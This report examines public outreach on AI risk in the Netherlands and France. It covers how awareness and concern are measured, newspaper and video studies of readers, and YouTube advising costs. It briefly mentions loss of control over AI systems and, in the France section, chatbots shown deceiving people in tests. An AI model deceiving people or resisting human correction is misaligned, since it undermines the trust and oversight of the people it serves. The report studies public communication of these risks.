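# Informing the public about AI risk in non-English-speaking countries

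## What outreach on AI risk tries to change, and how change is measured

Public outreach on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) is an organised effort to tell non-specialists about the harm that AI systems cause now or could cause later. Charities, researchers, journalists and campaign groups do this through videos, newspaper articles, lectures and street protests. Outreach does not include training new researchers or briefing officials, who have a professional reason to listen. Most outreach material is in English, as is most of the research on whether it works, so organisers in Amsterdam, Madrid or São Paulo have to judge how much of the material and research applies to their own audiences.

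The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. People already encounter some of these risks, which can be called "everyday harms". Criminals use AI for scams and blackmail, chatbots make up information, and about 60% of jobs in advanced economies contain tasks that AI can perform or help with. Studies up to the end of 2025 found no effect on overall employment, though demand for early-career workers had begun to fall in some exposed occupations. Everyday harms also include bias and effects on children.

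Loss of control is a different kind of danger, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. In the worst case this leads to the death of all or nearly all people, a possibility known as AI extinction risk, existential risk or x-risk. Bengio and colleagues write that some experts consider extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A 2023 survey asked 1,321 AI researchers for the probability that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, which is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. Outreach misrepresents expert opinion if it presents extinction as a settled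 forecast or as a fantasy.

### Four outcomes

A message about AI risk can change four things in the person who receives it:

- **Awareness:** whether the risk comes to mind at all.
- **Knowledge:** whether the person can describe the risk correctly, including what experts dispute.
- **Concern:** how much it worries them.
- **Support for policies:** whether they want a government to act, and how.

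People can believe a warning about AI and worry about it without supporting a policy response. *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (UC Merced, 2025) summarises an American experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 adults to a control group or to one of three messages, which predicted job losses from "transformative AI" in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Shorter timelines made respondents slightly more anxious about their jobs but did not meaningfully change their support for government responses such as retraining. Respondents also did not much revise their estimates of when the losses would come, so the messages may have failed to change policy support because they did not convince people of the timeline.

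Zhang had earlier found the same pattern in three experiments, described in the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019), where raising awareness of automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers. But in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh gave American workers information on the probability of job loss by occupation, and the levels of taxation and government handouts those workers preferred changed. Perhaps people's policy views respond to a figure for their own occupation but not to a general date, though the studies differ in other ways too.

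People can also become more aware of AI risk without knowing more about it. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a poll by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that works on public awareness of extinction risks. The group asks Americans, in an open question, to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, and it counts "robots" or "computers" as an answer about AI. Someone who gives that answer because they half remember a film about killer robots is therefore counted as aware. In a follow-up study of media items, the group scored concern separately, on a scale from 0 to 10.

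### Informing and persuading

Outreach can inform people, leaving them better able to judge for themselves, or persuade them of a conclusion the speaker chose beforehand. One video can do both, but success means something different for each. If a viewer ends up knowing more and worrying less, the video has informed them, but it has failed if the aim was to persuade them to worry more.

Accurate information can reduce alarm. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) ran a randomised experiment in the United States and Germany in which some respondents received scientific findings on how automation was likely to affect the labour market. The findings reduced their concern. Their demand for policies rose or fell depending on what they had believed before. The first version of the paper dates from July 2022, before ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to how Germans would respond to current evidence on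 AI and jobs.

Fear alone also leaves people with nothing to do. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes" (2026)*, a study of warnings about health information from chatbots, cites a meta-analysis of 127 papers which found that frightening messages generally worked, and worked better when they came with advice on how to respond. Such advice is easy to give about fraud, where people can hang up and ring the bank on a number they already have. An individual can do little alone about loss of control over AI, so organisers who want to suggest an action usually have to suggest a political one, such as signing a petition. This makes an information project partly a campaign, and organisers should expect their audience to notice.

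### Audiences and routes

The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), based on a survey of about 97,500 people in 48 countries and territories, gives the broadest recent picture of who can be reached, and where. Only 22% follow the news keenly, and they are the people most likely to see a newspaper article on AI. Another 42% sometimes or often avoid the news on purpose. Among those aged 18 to 24, 52% get their news mainly from social media, video networks or chatbots, whereas television is the main source for people aged 45 and over. Workers in jobs exposed to AI are found in all these groups. They have a personal reason to listen, though primarily to information about wages and retraining.

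Each route reaches some of these audiences better than others. Video creators are the obvious way to reach young people, because 51% of people aged 18 to 24 told the Reuters Institute that they pay attention to individual news creators on social and video networks, more than said the same of traditional news brands. Creators are a less certain way to reach people who avoid the news, because those who get news from creators consume more traditional media than the average respondent, and only 3% of people rely on creators alone. But most users of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok come across news while using them for something else, so a video can reach people who would never have looked for it.

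Journalists reach older and more attentive audiences, and their choices may matter more for AI than for familiar subjects. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) cites research according to which media coverage especially influences opinion on new technologies that people have little experience with. Translated books, articles and websites cost little to distribute but depend on people looking for them. Talks similarly depend on people choosing to attend. Of the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could compare before and after a talk at Harvard, only one had previously heard nothing about the arguments.

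Citizens' panels partly avoid that self-selection by choosing residents by lot. The residents hear from experts, deliberate over several days and write recommendations. A panel gives a few dozen people far more time with the subject than any video does, but it reaches everyone else only if the press or a parliament takes up the recommendations. Protests also depend on coverage to reach a wider audience, since the people taking part already agree.

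### Measuring the effect

The cheapest measure is a reach count, the number of people who had the chance to see something. It sets an upper limit on what a project can have achieved but doesn't measure what it did achieve. For 2021, the Existential Risk Observatory reported a combined claimed readership of about 1.2 million for two articles it had placed in the Dutch newspapers *De Telegraaf* and *Het Parool*. It then cited research in which 15 to 20% of readers changed their opinion after reading an opinion piece, with about half of the changes lasting. Together, these figures imply 90,000 to 120,000 lasting changes of opinion. That estimate assumes that everyone who reads the newspapers read the articles, and it falls to a tenth if only one in ten did. The persuasion rate also comes from other articles on other subjects.

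Asking people directly how a message affected them is an unreliable way to measure change. Noah C. Wilson reported on the Effective Altruism Forum that, after respondents were shown a message of about three minutes on catastrophic AI risk, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Respondents who have just received a warning can easily tell which answer the researcher hopes for. Survey researchers call the resulting shift in answers a demand effect, and asking "are you now more worried?" makes it more likely.

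In a before-and-after study, the same people answer the same questions twice, and there is no comparison group. The Observatory's 2023 study of Dutch and American readers, *Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk*, and the Harvard study both have this design. In the Harvard study, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that advanced AI threatens extinction, and the physicist Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him. The median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, but respondents chose from seven wide brackets, and the median moved only from one bracket to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the participants did not change their answer.

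Kestin and Soares list the main weaknesses of their evaluation. People had chosen to attend an event with a provocative title, only some of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys, and those who had just heard the case for high risk may have felt social pressure to agree with it. Anonymous polling reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. Another weakness is that the speaker co-wrote the evaluation of his own talk. Participants became more confident in their estimates, newcomers most of all, but no question tested their knowledge, so it is unclear whether they understood the argument better.

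A randomised experiment supplies the missing comparison. Researchers decide by chance who sees the message, so the groups should otherwise be alike, and a later difference between their answers can be attributed to the message. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

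The measured change depends on the wording of the question and the scale used for answers. In Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 5, about 6% of the scale's length. On a scale from 1 to 10 the rise was 0.31, about 3% of the length, and it was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. After the first experiment, they had also noticed that their "capability" question might mix how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, so they split it up. An organiser who reads that a message "raised concern" therefore needs to know the exact question before comparing the result with another.

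Random assignment has other limits. Participants in a paid survey read material that they would scroll past at home. After reading five headlines about catastrophe, they can also guess the study's purpose as well as a lecture audience can, so randomisation doesn't remove demand effects, in which people give the answers they think researchers want. Recording an action helps somewhat, and Hoes and Gilardi included a petition that participants could sign.

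Few of these designs measure how long an effect lasts. Kestin and Soares polled their audience on the evening of the event, and Hoes and Gilardi measured reactions within a single survey. An effect that fades in a week would look the same in either study as one that lasts for years. Measuring duration requires surveying the same people again some weeks later, which costs more, and some participants drop out before the second survey.

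Repeated polls follow opinion over longer periods, but they don't show what changed it. On the Observatory's open question, the share of Americans who named AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in a later round in 2026. With samples of 300, chance alone could easily produce the three-point rise between April 2023 and April 2024. The latest rise of ten points is harder to attribute to chance, although participants came from Prolific, an online panel whose members are not a random sample of the country. The Observatory describes the measure as rough and attributes the rise to faster AI progress and the incidents of summer 2026. That may well be right, but the poll cannot separate the effects of those causes from each other or from those of any outreach campaign.

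Poll results depend on the wording of the question as much as on when it is asked. Kestin and Soares note that in July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Three months earlier, only 12% of the Existential Risk Observatory's respondents had named AI without prompting. The first figure measures prompted concern, because the question names the danger and makes agreement easy by comparing it to two others. The second measures unprompted awareness, and it misses anyone who would have listed AI fourth. The Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* defends the open question as a better test of awareness than asking for probabilities. That seems right, but campaigners can't use the open question to find out how many people would support a law.

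### Why the language matters

A video in Dutch costs about as much to make as one in English but has far fewer possible viewers. Spanish and Portuguese have large audiences, but writers in all three languages have fewer reports, interviews and explanations to draw on than writers in English. They also have to translate terms coined in English, which can introduce errors.

The channels people trust for news also differ by country. Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark are the only countries in the Reuters Institute's survey where broadcast television news still leads or matches online news video. Social media and video networks are the main source of news for 18% of Germans, compared with 30% of respondents worldwide. Chatbot use for news doubled in a year in Spain but did not grow in France or Germany. Worry about false information online rose by eight percentage points in the Netherlands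 and nine in Belgium, which is a problem for anyone planning to explain an unfamiliar danger there through short videos. A plan that worked with American viewers may first need a different messenger.

There is little evidence to settle such choices. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. Of these, 28.3% studied the United States and 9.6% studied Germany. France, the Netherlands, Spain, Portugal and Brazil are not among the eight countries for which the review gives shares. Only 12.4% of the publications, or about 31, used survey experiments, and artificial general intelligence, the kind of system at the centre of most extinction arguments, was almost absent. The review used English search phrases, so it will have missed some work in other languages. Polling in France, Germany and Spain in September 2026 adds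 to what is known about opinion there but does not test messages.

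## The Netherlands: testing articles and videos on readers

The Existential Risk Observatory, a small foundation in Amsterdam, places warnings about AI in Dutch newspapers and studies how readers respond to them. Otto Barten, a physicist and sustainable energy engineer, founded it in May 2021 after giving up his work on the energy transition. The foundation aims to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing public debate. Barten and his colleagues thought that most people had never heard of existential risk, and that wider awareness would bring more researchers and money to the problem. They started in the Netherlands because they had contacts there, and hoped to copy the approach elsewhere if it worked.

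### Opinion articles and a debate

The founders preferred newspapers to social media. An opinion article has room for a fairly nuanced argument, and appearing in print makes it more credible, especially with an academic as co-author. The Existential Risk Observatory describes a simple routine for placing one: find academics who will help, hire a freelance press officer with experience in journalism, write the article together, send it to journalists who are already interested, and try again if necessary.

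The group's first target was to raise the number of articles about existential risk in major Dutch news outlets by 25%. It counted seven articles on existential risk and AI that the national print media had published in 2021 without its help. Because that number was so small, the group's own two articles, in *De Telegraaf* and *Het Parool*, were enough to meet the target, and it reported an increase of 29%. By 2023, Otto Barten could cite about ten articles in leading Dutch newspapers.

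Barten came to think these articles worked mainly through a few influential people. After the Observatory published two more, a leading columnist wrote about AI extinction risk, and another journalist proposed a public debate and offered to use his own network for it. Barten concluded that most of the informing happens in personal conversation, and that opinion leaders need to hear the same information from several sides. If he is right, a survey of ordinary readers will miss much of an opinion article's effect.

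The Existential Risk Observatory's *Organizing a debate with experts and MPs to raise AI xrisk awareness* describes a debate that filled all 320 free seats at Pakhuis de Zwijger, a debating centre in Amsterdam. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his warnings about advanced AI, spoke remotely and took questions. The five-person panel that followed included two members of parliament, Queeny Rajkowski of the VVD (then the largest governing party) and Lammert van Raan of the Party for the Animals. The event cost less than €2,000, or about €6 per seat. Two senior team members also spent roughly four weeks of full-time work on it over about three months. At normal salaries, their time would have cost far more than the venue.

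The organisers mainly wanted to influence the two politicians, who both asked for a follow-up meeting. The Observatory didn't expect them to act soon, since AI was one of perhaps fifty subjects that needed their time. A journalist in the audience said that AI existential risk was "now suddenly a thing". These are the organisers' own impressions, and they had advertised partly in WhatsApp groups for effective altruists, many of whom already worried about AI. Barten also lists a parliamentary motion for more AI safety research among the Observatory's results. Parliament passed it before the debate, and Barten doesn't explain what part the newspaper articles played.

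The organisers chose not to invite a sceptic, because they thought one might reduce their influence on the politicians and because sceptics could already be heard elsewhere. Several people in the audience said afterwards that they would have preferred more disagreement. Some Dutch critics could have provided it. Pledge Times' *Is humanity dying out due to AI?*, a translated Dutch article, quotes Marleen Stikker, director of the technology institute Waag Futurelab, who declined to sign a petition that Barten had helped to start in June 2023. She agreed with 80% of it, but saw no scientific evidence that AI would cause extinction and thought the idea distracted from disinformation and discrimination. A panel without a sceptic may persuade its audience, but it leaves them less able to judge how far experts disagree.

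Language and contacts also affected where the Observatory expanded. When planning for 2022, it rated six countries on their need for the work and on its capacity there, which depended mostly on its language skills, network and knowledge of the local media. It rated Germany "medium" on both, and France "medium" on need but "low" on capacity. It chose the United States, which it rated "high" on need and "medium" on capacity, and continued in the Netherlands. Much of its later work has been in English, including a fourth article in *TIME*, in which Barten proposed an international treaty on AI safety.

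### The Georgiadis study

Alexia Georgiadis ran the Observatory's first study of readers in December 2022, shortly after the release of ChatGPT. Otto Barten (2023) published the main results in *Paper Summary* the following March and has described the study as perhaps the first research on communicating AI extinction risk. Georgiadis recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through the online panel Prolific and divided them among ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants answered the same questions before and after reading one article or watching one video.

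The results are based on two questions. An open question asked participants to rank the events they believed could cause human extinction in the next century. Georgiadis counted people as more aware if they named AI after seeing the article or video but not before, or if they moved it higher up their list. She also asked participants to estimate, in percent, how likely AI was to cause human extinction within the century.

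Between 26% and 64% of participants became more aware by this definition, depending on the item, with an average of 40%. The mean estimate of the probability of extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. In answers to open-ended questions, people whose awareness had increased widely supported government regulation, but support for military involvement in AI development did not rise.

Videos had a larger effect than articles, by an average of 4.8%. The effect was also larger for women than for men, by 4.3%, and for people with a bachelor's degree than for people with other levels of education, by 3.0%. All three differences were statistically significant. Barten doesn't specify the scale, but these are probably percentage points on the probability question. Participants generally trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels, and they named scholarly articles as their preferred way to learn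 more. The videos' larger effect therefore doesn't mean that a YouTube video is an organiser's best choice.

There were only three videos, so one unusually good clip could explain much of their advantage. A CNN item about Stephen Hawking's warnings stood out, and two readers of the summary disagreed about why. Geoffrey Miller thought it was because Hawking was a respected scientist and less divisive than Elon Musk. Jakub Kraus replied that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had produced unremarkable results, and that most of the CNN clip was an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, whom he considered an excellent speaker. To test either explanation, researchers would have to have different speakers deliver the same words, which this study didn't do.

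### Dutch participants and Dutch articles

Barten's summary does not give the number of Dutch participants, but 150 is a reasonable estimate. Seven of the ten items were in English. The other three were Dutch newspaper articles, one from *AD* and two from *Trouw*, and Georgiadis presumably showed these to the Dutch participants. That would leave 350 Americans.

The published figures on awareness fit this estimate. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), a survey report that builds on the Observatory's method, reports that about 7% of the American participants and 11% of the Dutch named AI at the outset. The Observatory later gave a starting figure of 6.9%. This figure probably describes 350 Americans, because 24 out of 350 rounds to 6.9% and no whole number out of 500 does.

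The Dutch may have been slightly more aware of AI risk than the Americans before they read anything, but the evidence is weak. If there were 150 Dutch participants, 11% is 16 or 17 people. A gap this large between two groups of 150 would arise by chance about one time in six if the countries did not differ.

The study probably tested outreach in Dutch, but only with three newspaper articles. All the videos were in English, which complicates the comparison between video and text. If the Dutch articles had weaker effects than the English ones, they would have lowered the average for text and made video look better.

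There is some reason to expect weaker effects from the Dutch articles, because none of their three headlines mentions extinction. The *AD* article reported a former Google executive's warning about the dangers of AI. One *Trouw* headline was an appeal to readers to think about AI because it would determine their future, and the other was a call for a more ambitious digital agenda in The Hague. The *Washington Post* headline does mention extinction, and the YouTuber PewDiePie titled his video with the claim that we are all going to die. If the Dutch participants did respond less, the cause might have been the milder articles rather than anything about Dutch readers.

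Barten told one reader that the full paper compares average changes between countries and surveys. His summary charts the results of each survey, so a Dutch organiser can compare the *Trouw* articles with those from American outlets. However, only 50 people read each article, and the written findings do not compare the two countries.

### The follow-up on American news

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven newer items on 350 Americans, again 50 per item. It kept the two earlier questions and added one about how concerned participants were. Barten had co-written one of the articles with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In another, published in *TIME*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for shutting down advanced AI development.

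| Item | Participants who became more aware | Rise in mean estimate of extinction (percentage points) | Rise in mean concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| *TIME*, Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| *TIME*, Barten and Yampolskiy | not stated | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |

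The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets are more effective. More than 80% of participants expressed some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC or *TIME* after seeing an item from one of them, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News surveys. That is plausible, but the items differed in other ways. The Fox News video showed the White House responding to concerns about AI, whereas CNN's showed Stuart Russell explaining why AI experiments must be paused. The Fox News video might have had little effect whichever channel showed it. Longer articles also tended to raise awareness more, though there were exceptions and too few articles to establish a trend.

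The follow-up also asked about policy. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium and Government Intervention* reports whether participants thought that AI companies should stop training systems more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. On average, the share answering "yes" rose from 24% before participants saw the material to 39% afterwards. Support for a government ban, if the companies did not pause quickly, rose from 22% to 35%. The Observatory writes that a majority favoured stopping or considering a stop, but that majority includes people who answered "maybe".

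The CNN and CNBC items, which both argued for a pause by the companies, had the strongest effect on these answers. Afterwards, 54% of their viewers supported such a pause. This suggests that a specific proposal can gain support when an expert explains it, but it isn't evidence that a general warning about AI would have the same effect. Support for a pause didn't rise in the Fox News surveys. Participants also rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote in a referendum on a pause. The average rose by 1.5 points after the CNN item and after Yudkowsky's article, but by only 0.1 and 0.3 after the Fox News items.

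Some of the Observatory's reporting is careless. The follow-up gives the number of participants as 350 in one part and 300 in the other, although both parts describe seven surveys of 50 people. The Observatory also reports that awareness before the surveys grew by 178% between December 2022 and April 2023, but the increase from 6.9% to 12.3% is 78%.

Neither study shows whether the effects lasted. Georgiadis did not contact her participants again, and Barten relies on earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist. The Observatory acknowledges that its follow-up measured only short-term effects and recommends studies that track people over time.

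### How much the design can support

Neither study had a comparison group, so the Observatory couldn't measure how much answers change just because people are asked the same question twice. It also couldn't measure demand effects, where participants give the answers they think the researchers want.

This matters especially for the open question, because the article has already prompted people to think of AI when they answer it again. If they then mention AI, that may show only that they read the article. Even so, about 60% of participants in the Georgiadis study did not add AI to their list or move it up. Some may have found the argument unconvincing, and others may have repeated their earlier answers to finish quickly.

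Vasco Grilo, another reader of the summary, criticised how the study scored changes in the probability estimate. It counted any rise, however small, as an effect and any fall as no effect. Suppose an article has no influence, but 30% of people change their answer at random because they are guessing. In a survey of 50, that is 15 people, of whom seven or eight will happen to move up, so about 15% of participants look "more aware". A similar number move down, but they are counted as unaffected. Subtracting the falls from the rises would give the correct answer of about zero.

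This problem doesn't undermine the main results. The increase from 13.5% to 20.3% compares two averages, so it includes people whose estimates fell. On the open question, people count as more aware only if they name AI the second time. If an article had no effect, about as many people would name AI afterwards as before, roughly one in ten. Random changes therefore couldn't make many more than one in ten look more aware, and even the weakest item reached 26%. The material changed people's answers, but the study can't separate real changes of mind from demand effects. A comparison group that read about AI without any mention of extinction would have helped distinguish them.

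A few people can also shift the average in such small surveys. One participant who moves from 10% to 90% raises the mean of a group of 50 by 1.6 percentage points. The Existential Risk Observatory noticed this in its follow-up, where the CNN and Fox News items raised the median much less than they raised some of the means. Elsewhere it admits that some participants do not take its questions seriously and that some answers contradict each other.

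Small groups also make it hard to rank the items. If 40% of 50 respondents become more aware, the margin of error is about plus or minus 14 percentage points. The difference between the best and worst items in the Georgiadis study is too large to be due to chance, but most of the rankings in between could be. In the follow-up, *The Economist* ranked above CNN by only two people.

The sample was not representative either. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of Rethink Priorities, warned that Prolific's American users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Barten replied that small samples are enough to detect large changes, which is true but doesn't address whether the participants were representative. The Dutch participants probably posed a different problem. Prolific is an English-language website, so its Dutch users are likely to read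 English well and may already follow English-language news about AI. The study may therefore have included few people who depend on Dutch sources, the group with the most to gain from Dutch outreach.

### Using the open question elsewhere

The Observatory's open question has proved useful for measuring awareness when researchers ask it without showing people anything first. In summer 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults the question and weighted the answers by age, education, vote and other characteristics to match the population. An AI model sorted the answers into categories, and researchers checked them by hand. About 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction.

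In 2023, the polling company YouGov gave Britons a list of possible causes of extinction, and about 17% chose AI. Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations for why fewer people name AI without a list. People may not think of AI by themselves but find it plausible when they see it listed, or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. If embarrassment is the reason, some of the rise in unprompted awareness since then could come from people feeling freer to mention a worry they already had.

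An open question also doesn't measure how likely people think extinction is. It is expensive, because someone has to read and classify the answers, and Rethink Priorities left it out of its larger regular survey for that reason. But a small organisation in another country could afford a few hundred answers, and the question is short enough to translate without much risk of changing its meaning.

Later research has addressed some of the other weaknesses, but not for Dutch readers. Hoes and Gilardi used random comparison groups in the United States and Britain. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a summary of an Oxford dissertation, compared emotional appeals among 1,200 Americans. The Observatory's own awareness series has also tracked Americans.

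### Distress and the right to know

When the Observatory published its results online, a commenter planning a similar project objected to how it measured success. The commenter accepted that informing people accurately sometimes means telling them about a danger to their lives, but did not want to count giving more people "a new nightmare to stress them out" as an achievement.

Barten replied that some distress was unavoidable. A talk on existential risk by the philosopher Anders Sandberg had distressed him too, but it also led him to work he found meaningful, and he never regretted hearing it. He compared AI with climate change, saying that nobody he knew wished they had been kept unaware of it in the 1990s, and that many would be angry if someone had deliberately hidden it from them. He believed that people have a right to know and that campaigners should not decide for others what is good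 for them to hear.

His evidence that outreach does little harm is weak. Before starting its campaigns, the Observatory looked at social media responses to existing articles about existential risk and found no significant signs of panic or depression. But people who become anxious after reading an article don't necessarily post about it. The follow-up's concern scale can't show whether readers were distressed, because a rise from 5 to 6 could mean a sensible interest in the subject or a sleepless night. The Observatory could have asked readers about distress, and asked again a few weeks later, at little extra cost.

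The comparison with climate change also has limits, since scientists agree far more about global warming than AI researchers do about extinction. If people have a right to know about the danger, they have the same right to know about this disagreement. The Observatory's scoring doesn't reflect that. If a careful article had lowered someone's estimate of the chance that AI would kill everyone from 60% at the start of the survey to 10%, the scoring would have counted the article as having no effect on that person.

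The commenter proposed instead asking people whether society should fund research to make AI systems safer. They assumed that most people already had a vague idea of robots taking over and mainly needed to hear that researchers were working on the problem. Barten disagreed, because more than 90% of the people the Observatory had surveyed did not mention AI or robots when listing the three most likely causes of extinction. But people who left AI off their list may still have heard the idea before. An organiser could ask both questions, and also test whether people can describe what experts disagree about.

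## France: advising YouTube creators

In France, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA, "AI Safety Centre") has given free scientific advice to YouTubers making videos about AI, whereas the Dutch campaigners wrote their own articles and persuaded newspapers to print them. One of the videos it advised on passed 4 million views.

CeSIA started work in Paris in March 2024, and within a year it had eight employees, three freelancers and a group of volunteers. Its executive director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, teaches a university course on AI safety. Besides public outreach, the organisation teaches, does technical research and advises government. It addresses the public because it thinks that policymakers are swayed by the concerns of their families, colleagues and communities.

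In a funding proposal, CeSIA argues that researchers have produced plenty of knowledge about AI risk, but organisations like itself need a long time to build an audience. The good educational channels mostly reach people who are already convinced. An established creator already has followers, who may trust a familiar face more than an institution or an advert.

ControlAI, a British campaign group, drew far more views by paying YouTube creators than through its own channel. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that all the videos on ControlAI's channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTuber drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the American science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. Both videos were in English. CeSIA hoped to reach comparable numbers, initially in French and English, using only some staff time.

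### How the advice works

A CeSIA staff member looks for creators with large, engaged audiences, preferably people who already explain science, and offers to help them cover AI risk. If a creator accepts, CeSIA checks the facts in the script, works on the argument and suggests angles. It can also introduce the creator to well-known researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Creators keep their usual style and decide what goes into the video. CeSIA doesn't pay them. It considered sponsoring videos, but estimated that this would cost between €50,000 and more than €1 million.

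When CeSIA presents AI risks itself, it generally describes failures that researchers have already demonstrated and avoids more theoretical ideas such as the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent AI system could pursue almost any goal. This is sensible for a general audience, since a creator can check a documented failure and show it on screen. But a demonstration that a chatbot has deceived someone in a test does not explain how AI could cause human extinction, and a video that leaves out the theory has to connect the two some other way.

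The advisers also try to influence the tone. CeSIA says it steered Ego, whose video has 4 million views, away from a message that would have been too gloomy and might have left viewers feeling helpless. Sponsors usually want a say in the message too, but a free adviser has less leverage than a sponsor because the creator loses nothing by ignoring the advice.

The last step is disclosure. CeSIA accepts that substantial expert help is a "material connection", a term from advertising rules for a relationship the audience should know about. It cites American guidelines as an example, so an organiser in France would still have to check the French rules. CeSIA says the YouTubers mentioned it in their video descriptions, and it considers the remaining risk minimal because it works for free.

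That may be enough legally, but many viewers never open a video's description. They also have a reason to care who advised the creator, even if no one was paid. CeSIA campaigns for binding limits on AI, and the two experts it offers to introduce are both known for their warnings about AI. A creator who relies on CeSIA for fact-checking may get every fact right and still hear little from researchers who think the danger is exaggerated. A spoken sentence naming the adviser and its position would let viewers take that into account.

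### Ego and IA Mania

CeSIA gives results for two videos. It spent about 20 hours advising Ego on a video that got more than 4 million views in its first months. It spent about 10 hours advising IA Mania, whose earlier videos had favoured faster AI development, on a video that got 25,000 views. IA Mania was the first YouTuber CeSIA tried to advise, and CeSIA says it was not aiming very high.

In its launch announcement, CeSIA said that it had advised, collaborated with or given interviews to nine French YouTubers, including these two. It hasn't published view counts for the other seven, so nobody outside the organisation can calculate a typical result. An average of these two wouldn't be informative either, because one video has 160 times as many views as the other.

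The announcement also claimed that one video, evidently Ego's, had got more than 3 million views in a month and so had reached almost 10% of French YouTube users. CeSIA assumed that half the population, about 34 million people, uses the site, and 3 million is 9% of that. But the number of views overstates how many French users the video reached, because some people watch a video twice, or start it on a phone and finish it on a computer, and a French video also attracts viewers in Belgium, Switzerland, Canada and French-speaking Africa.

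If a quarter of the views came from outside France and each French viewer accounted for 1.2 views on average, the video would have reached about 1.9 million people in France, or 5% to 6% of the country's YouTube users. That would still be a very large audience for 20 hours of advice. CeSIA could replace these guesses with real figures if Ego shared his channel's statistics, which report unique viewers and the countries where people watched.

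CeSIA doesn't report any survey of what viewers learned, and the evidence of the video's effect comes mainly from comments on CeSIA's funding proposal. Clément Dumas wrote that the video had made AI safety "much more mainstream in France". He said that many of his relatives had asked him about it, and that many students at a talk he gave on AI safety at his university had seen it and already knew the basics. Students who attend such a talk are more likely than others to have watched a video on the subject, and relatives of someone who works on AI safety know whom to ask. His account is evidence that some viewers remembered the video and talked about it, but not of how many did.

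Another commenter, Carolina Oliveira, noted that more than 300,000 people had liked the video, about 7.6% of its views, and put the average for MrBeast, one of the world's most popular YouTubers, at about 3.4%. The audience clearly enjoyed the video, but people may have liked it because it was exciting or because they like everything Ego makes.

CeSIA also says that TF1, France's main television channel, asked it for an internal presentation after the video came out, and that a television documentary company got in touch. Otto Barten saw similar interest from Dutch journalists after his group's articles appeared. Neither CeSIA nor Barten's group can show how much coverage resulted from its work.

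Without much difficulty, researchers could have surveyed a few hundred French adults, showing half of them Ego's video and the other half one of his videos on another subject, then asking both groups the same questions about AI a few weeks later. Questions about facts and expert disagreements would have shown whether people understood the argument, not just whether it worried them.

### What a view costs

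CeSIA asked for $36,000 to employ one person for six months, or $18,000 for three. It estimated a 50% chance that six months of work would bring more than 2 million views within a year of the videos' release, a 25% chance of more than 4 million, a 10% chance of more than 10 million and a 1% chance of more than 50 million. It put the cost at $0.01 a view.

That price depends on whether one uses the median or the mean forecast. At the median of 2 million views, each view costs $0.018. The cost falls to between $0.009 and $0.012 only at the mean, which CeSIA puts at 3 to 4 million. The mean is higher because a single hit can bring in more views than dozens of ordinary videos. Even with each range in the forecast counted at its lowest value, the mean is 2.5 million, and more than half of that comes from the one-in-ten chance of exceeding 10 million. A donor who funds many such projects can reasonably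 go by the mean, but one who funds only this project is as likely as not to pay more than $0.018 per view.

CeSIA's budget works out at $40 an hour for about 900 hours. At that rate, the advice to Ego cost $800, or 0.02 cents per view. The advice to IA Mania cost $400, or 1.6 cents per view, which is close to the median forecast. CeSIA could therefore meet the forecast without another video as successful as Ego's, as long as it kept getting about as many views per hour of advice as it had from IA Mania's. It also notes that established YouTubers have fairly predictable audiences, and gives 100,000 to 500,000 views as an example for popular science channels. It would take between four and twenty such videos to reach 2 million views.

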